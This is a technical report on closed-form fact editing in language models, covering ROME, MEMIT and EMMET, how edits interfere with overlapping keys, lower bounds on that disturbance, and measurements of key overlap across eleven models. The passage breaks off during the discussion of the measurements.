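# Overlapping keys as a limit on closed-form fact editing in language models

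## Facts as keys and values in a weight matrix, 1972 to 2022

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained language model by altering the model's weights directly, without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text, and it learns facts from its training text. For example, after "The Space Needle is in downtown" it predicts "Seattle". Some of these facts are wrong from the start or go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct a handful of them is too expensive. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites one fact in about two seconds on a single graphics card. MEMIT, from the same group later that year, rewrites facts in batches. Both methods make closed-form edits. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in many small steps, whereas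 a closed-form edit calculates the new weights with a formula that solves a least-squares problem, which means finding the matrix with the smallest total squared error.

The formula treats one weight matrix in the model as a memory, where each key represents a subject and the matrix returns a value for that key. An old weakness of such memories is that when two keys point in similar directions, writing a new value for one also changes the value returned for the other.

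### A matrix as a memory

Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, and Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, arrived at the same design independently. To store a key k and a value v, both lists of numbers, multiply every entry of v by every entry of k. The products fill a matrix, written vkᵀ. To store several pairs, add their matrices together:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

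To recall a value, multiply the matrix by its key:

Wk₁ = v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁) + …

The dot product k₂·k₁ measures how much the two keys point in the same direction, and it is zero when they are orthogonal (at right angles). If all the keys are orthonormal, meaning orthogonal and of length 1, every term but the first vanishes and the matrix returns v₁ exactly. If other keys overlap with k₁, the output also includes a share of their values. Kohonen called this "crosstalk" and pointed out that it can have the same sign as the stored data or the opposite sign, so it can strengthen a value as well as corrupt it. Later work on editing mostly calls it interference.

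Two keys in a plane are enough to show the effect. Let k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. Let the values be v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). The matrix W then has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying W by k₁ gives (1, 0.6), which is all of v₁ plus 60% of v₂.

In Anderson's model of memory in the brain, one group of neurons projects to another, and learning changes each connection by the product of the activity at its two ends, which adds vkᵀ to the weight matrix. Recall then gives the stored pattern plus "a calculable amount of noise" from the other pairs stored in the same connections. For random, uncorrelated patterns, he found that the variance of each connection grows in proportion to the number of pairs, so the noise builds up steadily as more pairs are stored.

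Overlap between keys is also useful. Kohonen showed that an incomplete key can still recall an item if it correlates strongly with the key used for storage, and in a small simulation he recovered two superimposed patterns from fragments of each. But any other key similar to the stored one must then also recall the item to some degree. A fact edit should carry over to rewordings of the same question without affecting other questions, and both goals depend on the same dot product between keys.

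The crosstalk in the plane example comes partly from storing the pairs as a simple sum. Kohonen later replaced the sum with the matrix that minimises the squared error over all pairs, a step that Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain clearly in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. For the two keys above, that matrix has the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and it returns both values exactly even though the keys overlap. This works as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others, so in a plane it fails at the third key. For example, k₃ = (0, 1) equals 1.25k₂ − 0.75k₁, so Wk₃ must equal 1.25Wk₂ − 0.75Wk₁ for any W. Fixing the values at k₁ and k₂ therefore fixes the value at k₃, and any later change to it changes at least one of the others. In a space of m dimensions, the same happens to every key after the m-th independent one, and least squares can then only spread the error across the pairs.

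Bau and colleagues moved from storing associations to editing them. They treated one layer of an image-generating network as an associative memory and looked for the matrix that returns a new value exactly at one chosen key while adding as little squared error as possible over all the old pairs. They used this method to make a generator of church images draw treetops growing out of the towers. ROME applies the same constrained problem to language models, where it has a closed-form solution.

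### The output matrix of an MLP layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, its hidden state, through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the hidden state. The first is information from earlier tokens, which attention brings in. The second is the output of a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. The MLP's input matrix projects the hidden state up to a wider vector, a nonlinearity acts on each entry and suppresses most of the negative ones, and an output matrix projects the result back down. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) studied a 16-layer model in which the hidden state had 1,024 entries and the wider vector had 4,096.

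Geva and colleagues described the MLP as a memory with one entry per neuron, where a neuron is one position in the MLP's wide hidden vector. Each row of the input matrix served as a key that detects a pattern, and the matching row of the output matrix served as its value. They sampled 160 keys and had human experts read the 25 training passages that activated each one most. The experts found a recognisable pattern for every key; one key in the top layer responded to text about television shows. But the same experiments are evidence against the idea that a single neuron holds a single fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it.

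Meng and colleagues dropped the per-neuron view and treated the whole wide vector as one key k, with m entries, and the output matrix W as a linear associative memory that returns the value v = Wk. Any matrix can serve as such a memory, since it maps vectors to vectors. Later work has settled on this usage, in which keys are activations. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the layer as making keys from its input and then adding up the values that go with them.

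A transformer has many layers and many tokens, so Meng and colleagues still had to decide which key belongs to a fact. They used a procedure they named causal tracing. They took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completed correctly. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%, which fell to 8.5% when they added random noise to the subject's tokens at the input. They then ran the noisy prompts again, restoring individual hidden states to their values from the original run to see which ones raised the probability of the right answer.

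As expected, restoring the state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, helped a good deal. Restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also helped, which was unexpected. A single hidden state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. When the team restored the contributions of MLPs and attention separately, over runs of ten layers, the MLPs at this site recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. From this they hypothesised that middle-layer MLPs look up properties of a subject once the model has read its full name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt. The pattern is an average and does not hold for every name, since the decisive token for "Mitsubishi Electric" was "Mitsubishi".

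Tracing finds where information passes through, but the places where restoration has the most effect are not necessarily the places where edits work best. Hase and colleagues showed this in later work, cited in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different kind of architecture. The description of an MLP as a memory has stronger support. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *MLPs are Hebbians* that an MLP equals a sum of stored values weighted by key similarity, just as in 1972, once a linear transformation has evened out how heavily the stored keys use each direction. This algebraic identity holds for any MLP whose stored keys span the space, but it does not show that a given fact is stored in a given layer. Researchers still use the bare linear memory as the simplest model of factual recall, as Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026)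 do in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*.

### One fact from prompt to value

A fact can be written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model processes the tokens from left to right, and each token can draw only on those before it. At the last token of "Space Needle", the input matrix and nonlinearity of a middle-layer MLP produce a wide vector, the key. The output matrix turns the key into a value, which the layer adds to the hidden state. Neighbouring layers add their own contributions, attention copies the accumulated information to the last token of the prompt, and the final layer turns it into a high probability for "Seattle".

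To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME edits one MLP layer, layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. It first computes the key by running the subject's name through the model after short random prefixes and averaging the resulting vectors, so that the key depends less on any one context. It then searches for a new value, a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token. A second term in the search objective keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones. Finally, ROME changes the output matrix so that the key returns the new value.

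The key represents only the subject. When a sentence begins with the subject, the model computes the key before it processes any of the relation, so the Space Needle's city, height and architect all share one key, and one value has to serve all of them. This is why the editing objective includes a term that protects the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a". An edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" is a separate association and would need a second edit.

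### Scoring an edit

The same paper introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records for testing edits, each specifying a false fact to insert into the model. False facts make a stricter test because the model gives the new answer a low probability before the edit, so a method can't score well on what the model already knew. Record 1067 moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, with the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". It also includes two rewordings, one of them "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten neighbourhood prompts about other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society.

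The record yields three measures:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object (Glasgow) is more probable than the old one (Ankara) on the edit's own prompt.
- Generality is the same share on the rewordings.
- Specificity, which many papers call locality, is the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the old object remains more probable than the new one. The Red Crescent should stay in Ankara.

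On GPT-2 XL, with 7,500 records, Meng and colleagues obtained these percentages:

| | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning, meaning ordinary training on the new fact, spread the new answer to neighbouring subjects when run without a limit and often failed on rewordings when run with one. ROME did well on both counts. The unedited model's specificity score of about 78% is the ceiling, so ROME lost under three points. In an example from the same paper, an edit made medicine the field of the physicist Pierre Curie. Two other editing methods also moved the physicist Robert Millikan into medicine, but ROME did not.

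The neighbourhood prompts were designed to test for overlapping keys. Meng and colleagues chose subjects that share the relation and the old object because the model represents such subjects similarly, so these subjects are affected most when a linear method's edit spreads beyond its target. Meng and colleagues also used zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark that checks one unrelated fact drawn at random, and its specificity score hardly changed for any method.

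CounterFact has gaps of its own, though. Its specificity score tests facts about other subjects but not other facts about the same subject, such as the year Gazi University was founded. It compares two probabilities and does not check what the model would write. The scores above also describe a model after only one edit. A loss of under three points among the nearest neighbours looks harmless for one fact but might not after a thousand.

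### More directions than dimensions

Whether editing one fact has only small effects on others depends on how the model arranges its keys. A model that needed only a few keys could make them all orthogonal. But a layer with m neurons can hold at most m mutually orthogonal keys, and for m = 4,096 that is far fewer than the number of things a language model has to distinguish.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can get around this limit. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly orthogonal vectors, but the number of almost orthogonal vectors, with every pair's cosine below some small threshold, grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so a network that tolerates a little overlap can use far more directions than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues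 call it superposition when a network uses such directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. The overlap causes what they call interference, in which one active feature looks like a faint activation of many others.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones an orthogonal axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Sharing dimensions works better when features are rare, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere with each other, and a nonlinearity after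 the recovery step removes much of the faint noise. They cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Applying superposition to fact editing takes some care, because superposition concerns features, while a key is the whole pattern of activity at one token and may contain many features. Two keys can therefore overlap simply because they have a feature in common. Gazi University and the Turkish Red Crescent are both Turkish institutions, so their keys could share a direction even in a network with enough dimensions to give every feature its own. Interference is also a bigger problem for the editor than it was in the toy networks, which had a nonlinearity to filter out small amounts of it. No nonlinearity follows the output matrix of an MLP, so any part of a new value that leaks to another key goes straight into the hidden state, and only later layers can reduce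 it.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) were the first to connect the two lines of work, in *Knowledge in Superposition*, and they found overlapping keys in every model they measured. ROME's least-squares problem requires an exact answer at one key and the smallest possible total error at the rest. If a model stores many more keys than the layer has dimensions, in almost orthogonal directions, the question is how much each closed-form edit changes the output at all the other keys.

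## What the 2022 closed-form edit does to every other stored key

ROME edits a fact by adding one matrix to a layer's output matrix. Two requirements determine the added matrix: the answer at the edited key must be exact, and the total change in output at the stored keys must be as small as possible. They also determine how much the output changes at each other key, and no exact edit of the matrix can make the total change smaller.

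### Deriving ROME's update

Let K be the matrix whose columns are the N stored keys, each with m entries. Let W be the output matrix before the edit, k_e the edited key and v its new value. The edit replaces W with W + Δ. Before the edit the matrix returned Wk_e, so it now returns v exactly when

Δk_e = δ, where δ = v − Wk_e.

The residual δ is the new value minus the value the matrix returned before the edit. The edit changes the output at any other stored key k_j by Δk_j, which would ideally be zero. Among all matrices Δ with Δk_e = δ, ROME uses the one that minimizes the sum of the squared lengths |Δk_j|² over the stored keys.

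*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) states the problem in this form. Meng and colleagues originally minimized the error against the values that training had stored, and assumed that W was already the least-squares solution for those values. Under that assumption the two problems have the same answer, because the squared error after the edit equals the squared error before it plus the total squared change. The assumption is doubtful, since training adjusts all the layers together to predict text and never solves a least-squares problem for one matrix. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still relies on it when deriving MEMIT's update. The version from Gupta and colleagues doesn't need it, because it aims to preserve the layer's current outputs, including any mistakes.

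The solution takes three steps:

1. Half the total squared change has the derivative ΔC with respect to Δ. Here C = KKᵀ is the second-moment matrix, the sum of k_jk_jᵀ over all the stored keys.
2. At the minimum, the derivative must vanish in every direction that the constraint Δk_e = δ leaves free. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, this means that ΔC = ak_eᵀ for some vector a, and so Δ = ak_eᵀC⁻¹.
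3. Putting this into Δk_e = δ gives a = δ / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e).

The edited matrix is therefore

W + δ(C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e).

The formula requires C to be invertible, which it is as long as the stored keys include m linearly independent ones. In GPT-2 XL, a key has m = 6,400 entries, four times as many as the hidden state's 1,600.

The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, which is why the method has "rank-one" in its name. The column δ is what the edit writes, and the row determines how much of it each key receives. Bau and colleagues pointed out that the row depends only on the edited key and C, not on any value. Editing the Space Needle's location to Paris therefore affects the same other keys, in the same proportions, as editing it to Rome, and the two edits differ only in δ.

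### The share that reaches another key

Multiplying the added matrix by another key k_j gives the change in the output at that key:

Δk_j = p(k_e, k_j) δ, where p(k_e, k_j) = k_eᵀC⁻¹k_j / k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e.

Hu and colleagues introduced this overlap coefficient p, the share of the edit's residual that appears at the other key. At the edited key, p is 1. At a key with p = 0.1, the output moves by a tenth of the residual, and at a key with a negative p it moves the opposite way. The outputs at all keys move along the line of δ, and p determines how far and which way.

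Ideally, p is close to 1 for a rewording of the edited fact and close to 0 for an unrelated fact. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same coefficient to measure how much of an edit made in English reaches the key for the same fact in another language, where p should also be high.

The coefficient is easier to picture after a change of coordinates called whitening, in which each key k becomes k̃ = C^(−1/2)k. Whitening shrinks the directions that the stored keys use heavily and stretches the ones they use little, until the second-moment matrix of the transformed keys is the identity. In whitened space the matrix C⁻¹ disappears from the formula:

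p(k_e, k_j) = k̃_e·k̃_j / |k̃_e|².

So p is the cosine of the angle between the two whitened keys, times the ratio of their lengths, |k̃_j| / |k̃_e|. Unlike a cosine, p can be larger than 1, and it is not symmetric. If k_j is twice as long as k_e in whitened space, k_j receives four times the share of an edit at k_e that k_e receives of an edit at k_j. Editing a short whitened key is therefore riskier, because for a given angle the other keys receive a larger share of the edit.

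A key is short in whitened space when it lies in directions that many other keys also use. Bau and colleagues interpreted this length in terms of probability. If keys follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the squared whitened length measures, up to constants, how much information it takes to specify the key. The more common a key's patterns are, the shorter the whitened key, so an edit to it spreads further.

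### Three keys in a plane

Suppose the stored keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their second-moment matrix C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). If the edited key k_e is the first one, then C⁻¹k_e = (2/3, −1/3) and k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e = 2/3. Dividing the first by the second gives the row (1, −0.5), so the added matrix is δ times that row. Using the raw key (1, 0) as the row is simpler and also returns the new value exactly at the edited key.

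| Stored key | Raw cosine with the edited key | Share of δ, ROME's formula | Share of δ, raw key as the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total squared share at the other two keys | | 0.5 | 1 |

With the raw key, the edit leaves the output at (0, 1) unchanged but adds the whole residual δ at (1, 1). ROME's formula tilts the row away from (1, 1), which halves the change there but also changes the output at (0, 1). No exact edit has a smaller total squared change over these two keys. An exact edit must send (1, 0) to δ, so its first column is δ and only its second column, w, is free. The edit changes the output at (0, 1) by w and at (1, 1) by δ + w, and |w|² + |δ + w|² is smallest at w = −δ/2, the value ROME's formula gives.

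The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but an edit at one changes the output at the other by half the residual, in the opposite direction. This is because the three keys lie mostly along the diagonal, so whitening shrinks that direction and widens the angle between the first two keys from 90 to 120 degrees, which has a cosine of −0.5.

Two keys can also overlap without an edit to one disturbing the other. The keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier crosstalk example have a raw cosine of 0.6, but if the memory stores only these two keys, ROME's formula edits the value for the first without changing the value for the second. Raw cosines between keys are therefore a poor guide to how much editing one fact disturbs another, since they can overstate or understate the effect.

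### The least that an exact edit can cost

Neither the ROME formula nor the coefficient p directly gives the amount of disturbance that is unavoidable. This report derives the calculation below from the formula rather than quoting it from the editing papers. The calculation assumes that N is larger than m and that the edited key is one of the N stored keys, as when an edit changes a fact the model already holds.

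It uses one more quantity, the leverage of a key:

h = k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e = |k̃_e|².

The term "leverage" comes from regression, where it measures how strongly a data point determines the fitted value at its own position. A stored key's leverage lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when no other stored key has a component along its direction and is small when many do. In the three-key example, every key has a leverage of 2/3.

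Start with one edit and add up the squared shares p(k_e, k_j)² over all the stored keys. The numerators sum to

k_eᵀC⁻¹(k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + …)C⁻¹k_e = k_eᵀC⁻¹CC⁻¹k_e = h,

and each denominator is h², so the squared shares sum to 1/h. The edited key itself accounts for 1 of this, because its share is 1. The other keys together receive 1/h − 1, and the total squared disturbance is that number times |δ|². In the three-key example 1/h is 1.5, which leaves the 0.5 in the table. A key with a leverage of 0.5 passes on a total of 1, and a key with a leverage of 0.01 passes on 99.

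Leverages can't all be high. After whitening, the squares of the stored keys' entries along each axis add up to 1, and there are m axes, so the N leverages add up to m. Their average is m/N. The average of 1/h is then at least N/m, since the average of reciprocals is never below the reciprocal of the average. Taking each stored key in turn as the one to edit, the other N − 1 keys therefore receive on average a total of at least N/m − 1. Dividing by N − 1 gives the mean squared overlap between two different stored keys:

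mean of p² ≥ (N − m) / (m(N − 1)).

The bound is exact when all the leverages are equal. They are equal in the example, where the bound is 1/4 and every overlap is 0.5 or −0.5. Telecommunications engineers have long used the same expression as a limit on how far apart N signals of equal strength can be in m dimensions.

Nobody knows N for a real language model, but the bound changes little once N is well above m. It approaches 1/m as N grows, so the root-mean-square overlap is then at least about 1/√m. At N = 2m, the minimum is already 71% of 1/√m.

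| Model | Entries in a key (m) | Smallest typical overlap for large N (1/√m) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3,072 | 0.018 |
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 0.0125 |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 0.008 |

These are also the typical cosines of two random directions in the same number of dimensions. In a model with far more stored keys than dimensions, the keys must overlap, on average, at least as much as random directions do.

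The minimum holds for every exact edit of the matrix, not only ROME's. Any other edit that writes δ at k_e equals ROME's Δ plus some matrix E with Ek_e = 0. When the squares are expanded, the cross term contains Ek_e and vanishes, so the total squared change over the stored keys is ROME's total plus the sum of |Ek_j|². A different exact edit can therefore reduce the change at some chosen keys, but the total change at the others rises by at least as much. To get below the minimum, a method has to accept inexact recall, change the keys themselves, or put the new fact somewhere other than this matrix.

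An overlap of 0.008 or 0.018 produces a change of about 1% or 2% of one residual, which is probably negligible for most facts. But the bound applies only to the mean of the squared overlaps. If GPT-2 XL stored 100,000 keys, the squared overlaps between an average edit and the other keys would total at least 14.6. If that total were spread evenly, the change at each key would be about 1.2% of the residual, which might not change any answers. If it were concentrated on 15 keys, the edit would write nearly the whole new value at each of them. Both distributions satisfy the bound, so only measurement can distinguish them.

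The bound also concerns the output of a single matrix, and a change there need not produce a wrong answer. A model that gives "Seattle" a much higher probability than "Paris" can tolerate a larger change than one that gives them nearly equal probabilities. But small changes from many edits can add up. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that ROME's accuracy on neighbouring facts fell steadily as they made more edits to the same model.

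### MEMIT gives up exact recall

When the edited key has low leverage, an exact edit causes a large change in what the other stored keys return, and ROME makes the edit however large that change is. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) needed to write thousands of facts at once and replaced the exact requirement with a penalty. Their method, MEMIT, minimises the sum of two squared errors: the change in what the stored keys return, and the gap between what each new key returns and what it should return.

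Let K₁ hold the new keys as its columns and R their residuals. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives Δ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ, so

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

A single new fact gives the simplest view of how MEMIT trades recall against disturbance to the stored keys. The algebra is again this report's own derivation. With one key, MEMIT's update equals ROME's multiplied by h/(1 + h), where h is k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e as before. C does not include the edited key here, so h can be larger than 1. MEMIT writes 91% of the residual if h is 10, but only 9% if h is 0.1. It writes the smallest share when h is small, which is when an exact edit would disturb the stored keys most. The total squared change at those keys is h/(1 + h)² times |δ|², which never exceeds a quarter of |δ|². When h is 0.1, that total is 0.08 times |δ|² with MEMIT, compared with 10 times |δ|² with ROME.

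The scale of C affects MEMIT's update but not ROME's. Doubling C halves both the numerator and the denominator of ROME's update, so the update stays the same. In MEMIT, doubling C gives the old keys twice the weight relative to the new ones. Meng and colleagues therefore multiply the average of kkᵀ by a chosen weight, typically 15,000, so the layer behaves as if it stored 15,000 average keys. For GPT-J, whose keys have 16,384 entries, an average token's key would then have an h of about 1.1, and MEMIT would write just over half of its residual.

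In practice MEMIT loses little recall on single facts. Gupta and colleagues edited 1,000 CounterFact facts one at a time, in a single layer, and compared it with a more stable implementation of ROME. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 97.9 | 75.3 |
| | MEMIT | 100.0 | 97.9 | 75.2 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 100.0 | 97.3 | 81.9 |
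| | MEMIT | 100.0 | 97.1 | 82.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | ROME | 100.0 | 96.7 | 80.8 |
| | MEMIT | 99.6 | 91.7 | 82.8 |

The methods' results are indistinguishable on the two older models. This fits the algebra if the keys of named subjects have much higher leverage than the key of an average token, or if a model needs only part of the new value to change its answer. On Llama-2, MEMIT gained two points of specificity and lost five points of generality, which is the expected tradeoff.

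A batch adds another source of conflict, because the new keys can overlap with each other as well as with the old ones. Gupta and colleagues also solved the batch problem with exact recall, in a method they call EMMET, whose update is

Δ = R(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹.

The matrix K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁ holds the whitened dot products between all pairs of new keys, with each key's h on the diagonal. If two new keys are nearly parallel in whitened space but must return very different values, exact recall requires two large updates that almost cancel. For two keys of equal whitened length with a whitened cosine of 0.99 and opposite residuals, the total disturbance is 100 times what it would be if the keys were orthogonal. Gupta and colleagues found that this matrix was often nearly singular, which makes the numerical result unreliable. They addressed this by adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry, which gives up some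 exactness. With this change, EMMET performed much like MEMIT on batches of up to 10,000 facts.

MEMIT also splits each edit's change to the hidden state equally among several layers, six of them in GPT-J. It edits from the lowest layer up and recalculates the keys and the remaining residual after each layer, so later layers can make up for part of what an earlier one failed to write. With six layers, the change at another key is a sixth as large in each layer, but the six changes add up in the hidden state. If two keys overlap equally in all six layers, the total is the same as for a single-layer edit. If the overlaps vary independently from layer to layer, the changes partly cancel and the typical total falls to about 41% of the single-layer change.

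### Which keys C stands for

The derivations assume that C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys that the layer stores. Because pretraining is opaque, those keys are unknown and C cannot be computed directly (*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026), so editors estimate it from a sample of text.

For ROME, Meng and colleagues collected 100,000 keys by running randomly chosen Wikipedia articles through the model. They kept the key for every token, not just the last tokens of subject names. For MEMIT, they made explicit the assumption that the keys the layer has memorised are a random sample of its inputs.

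With this estimate, the formula minimises the average disturbance over Wikipedia tokens. These include function words, punctuation and fragments of words, and only a minority end a subject's name. Frequent patterns get a large weight, while the key of an obscure town may be missing from the sample. The minimum derived above still applies to the sampled keys, but a missing key contributes nothing to the sum that the edit minimises, so its overlap with the edited key does not affect the choice of update, however large it is. This matters most for CounterFact's neighbouring subjects, whose names are rare in ordinary text.

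When the sample is in one language, the edit can also disturb keys from other languages. Verma and colleagues calculated C separately for English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B and found that it differed more between less related languages. For the distant pairs, the subspaces they compared were more than 75 degrees apart. Directions that look almost unused in an English sample may therefore be heavily used in Hindi text, and ROME's formula favours directions that look unused. The same reasoning applies to program code or any other text that the sample lacks, although Verma and colleagues compared only languages.

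Even a rough estimate of C is much better than none. In *Navigating the Dual Facets*, Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024) made successive ROME edits to LLaMA-2 models, with and without C. Without C, the formula uses the raw key as its row, like the alternative in the three-key example. They then tested the models' general abilities, not the edited facts. The models edited with C did better on every benchmark, and leaving C out markedly worsened question answering in several languages, common-sense questions and Python programming. The protection started to weaken after about 20 edits. With C, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score over eight benchmarks was 32.7 before editing, 32.6 after 10 edits, 26.8 after 20 and 18.3 after 100.

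## 2024: keys found to overlap in every model measured

The formula for a single ROME edit determines how much of that edit reaches every other key. *Knowledge in Superposition*, which Hu and colleagues posted in August 2024 and published the following year at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, extends the formula to a long series of edits. They also measured the overlap coefficient p between the keys of real facts in eleven language models. They concluded that overlapping keys are "the fundamental reason for the failure of lifelong editing", their name for sequential editing.

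The derivation holds up well for edits to a single layer, but the measurements are harder to interpret. This is because the largest overlaps in the published lists come from subjects whose names end in the same piece of text, and the statistic used to compare models ignores the overall size of the overlaps.

### From one edit to many

A second ROME edit starts from the matrix that the first one left behind. Let W₀ be the original output matrix and Wᵢ the matrix after i edits. Let e₁, e₂, … be the edited keys and v₁, v₂, … their new values. The residual of the i-th edit is then

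δᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁eᵢ,

so it depends on the current matrix and not on the original one. Every edit uses the same C and adds its own rank-one matrix, so the changes add up. After n edits, the output at the key k of an unedited fact has moved by

p(e₁, k)δ₁ + p(e₂, k)δ₂ + … + p(eₙ, k)δₙ.

For an edited fact the sum is shorter. The j-th edit sets the output at eⱼ to exactly vⱼ, which wipes out whatever the earlier edits had done there. Only later edits can disturb it:

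p(eⱼ₊₁, eⱼ)δⱼ₊₁ + … + p(eₙ, eⱼ)δₙ.

The newest edit is therefore intact, while the oldest has been exposed to interference from n − 1 later edits. Hu and colleagues expect the oldest edits to degrade most.

With the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from the previous section, an edit at (1, 0) with residual δ₁ moves the output at (0, 1) by −0.5δ₁. If the next edit is meant to change the original output at (0, 1) by d, its residual has to be d + 0.5δ₁, because it must also undo the first edit's effect there. The overlap is also −0.5 in the other direction, so the second edit moves the output at (1, 0) by −0.5d − 0.25δ₁. Even when d is zero and the second edit only restores the original output at (0, 1), the first edit loses a quarter of its change.

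Hu and colleagues call editing lossless when these sums are zero for every fact. An edit with a zero residual would change nothing, so they require p to be zero for every pair of keys, which they equate with the absence of superposition in whitened space. If C is the sum of kkᵀ over exactly the stored keys, the whitened keys are all orthogonal only when the stored keys are linearly independent, so at most m keys can meet this requirement. Kohonen's earlier least-squares memory has the same limit, which here applies to a series of edits.

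"Lossless" is a very strict standard, though, because a small change in the matrix's output need not change the model's answer. Whether lifelong editing is possible also depends on how large the overlaps are, but Hu and colleagues treat the existence of superposition as decisive. They also say the interference will grow linearly and without limit, but a sum of n terms with mixed signs need not grow in proportion to n.

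The derivation also assumes that the keys don't change when the matrix is edited. This is true when all the edits go into one layer, because a layer's keys depend only on the layers below it and on its own attention and input matrix, and ROME changes none of these. It is not quite true for MEMIT, which edits several layers. A later edit to a lower layer can shift the keys of earlier edits in higher layers, so the sums above don't fully describe what happens to an old MEMIT edit.

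### How they measured overlap

Hu and colleagues measured the overlaps on 128 facts, drawn at random from the CounterFact facts that all their models complete correctly. For each fact, they recorded the key at the last token of the subject in every layer. In "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French", for example, this is the last token of "Darrieux". They estimated C from Wikipedia text, as the original ROME work did, and calculated p for every ordered pair of facts, which gives a 128 × 128 matrix for each layer. The diagonal entries are all 1, so only the other 16,256 are informative. Each pair of facts contributes two of these, because p is not symmetric.

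The eleven models were GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, GPT-J, three sizes of Pythia (a family of models built for research), Llama-2 in two sizes, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Hu and colleagues tried samples of 16 facts and upwards, and settled on 128 after finding that the shape of the distribution had stopped changing.

The sample includes only facts that every model completes, and GPT-2 Small is a weak model, so many of the facts are easy. Some of the names give away the answer, as in "Honda S600, produced by" Honda. The pairs that Hu and colleagues list involve seven Microsoft products and four Honda vehicles. They also include the University of Washington twice, Afghanistan alongside the Kingdom of Afghanistan, and Croatia alongside the Independent State of Croatia. Meng and colleagues count 20,391 different subjects in the 21,919 records of CounterFact as a whole, so two records drawn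 at random almost never share a subject. The sample therefore probably contains far more near-duplicates than a random set of facts would.

### A peak at zero and a long tail

Hu and colleagues found nonzero overlaps in every layer of every model they measured. This was expected, because two vectors with thousands of entries are exactly orthogonal only by coincidence, and whitening with a C computed from Wikipedia text does not make these particular 128 keys orthogonal to each other.

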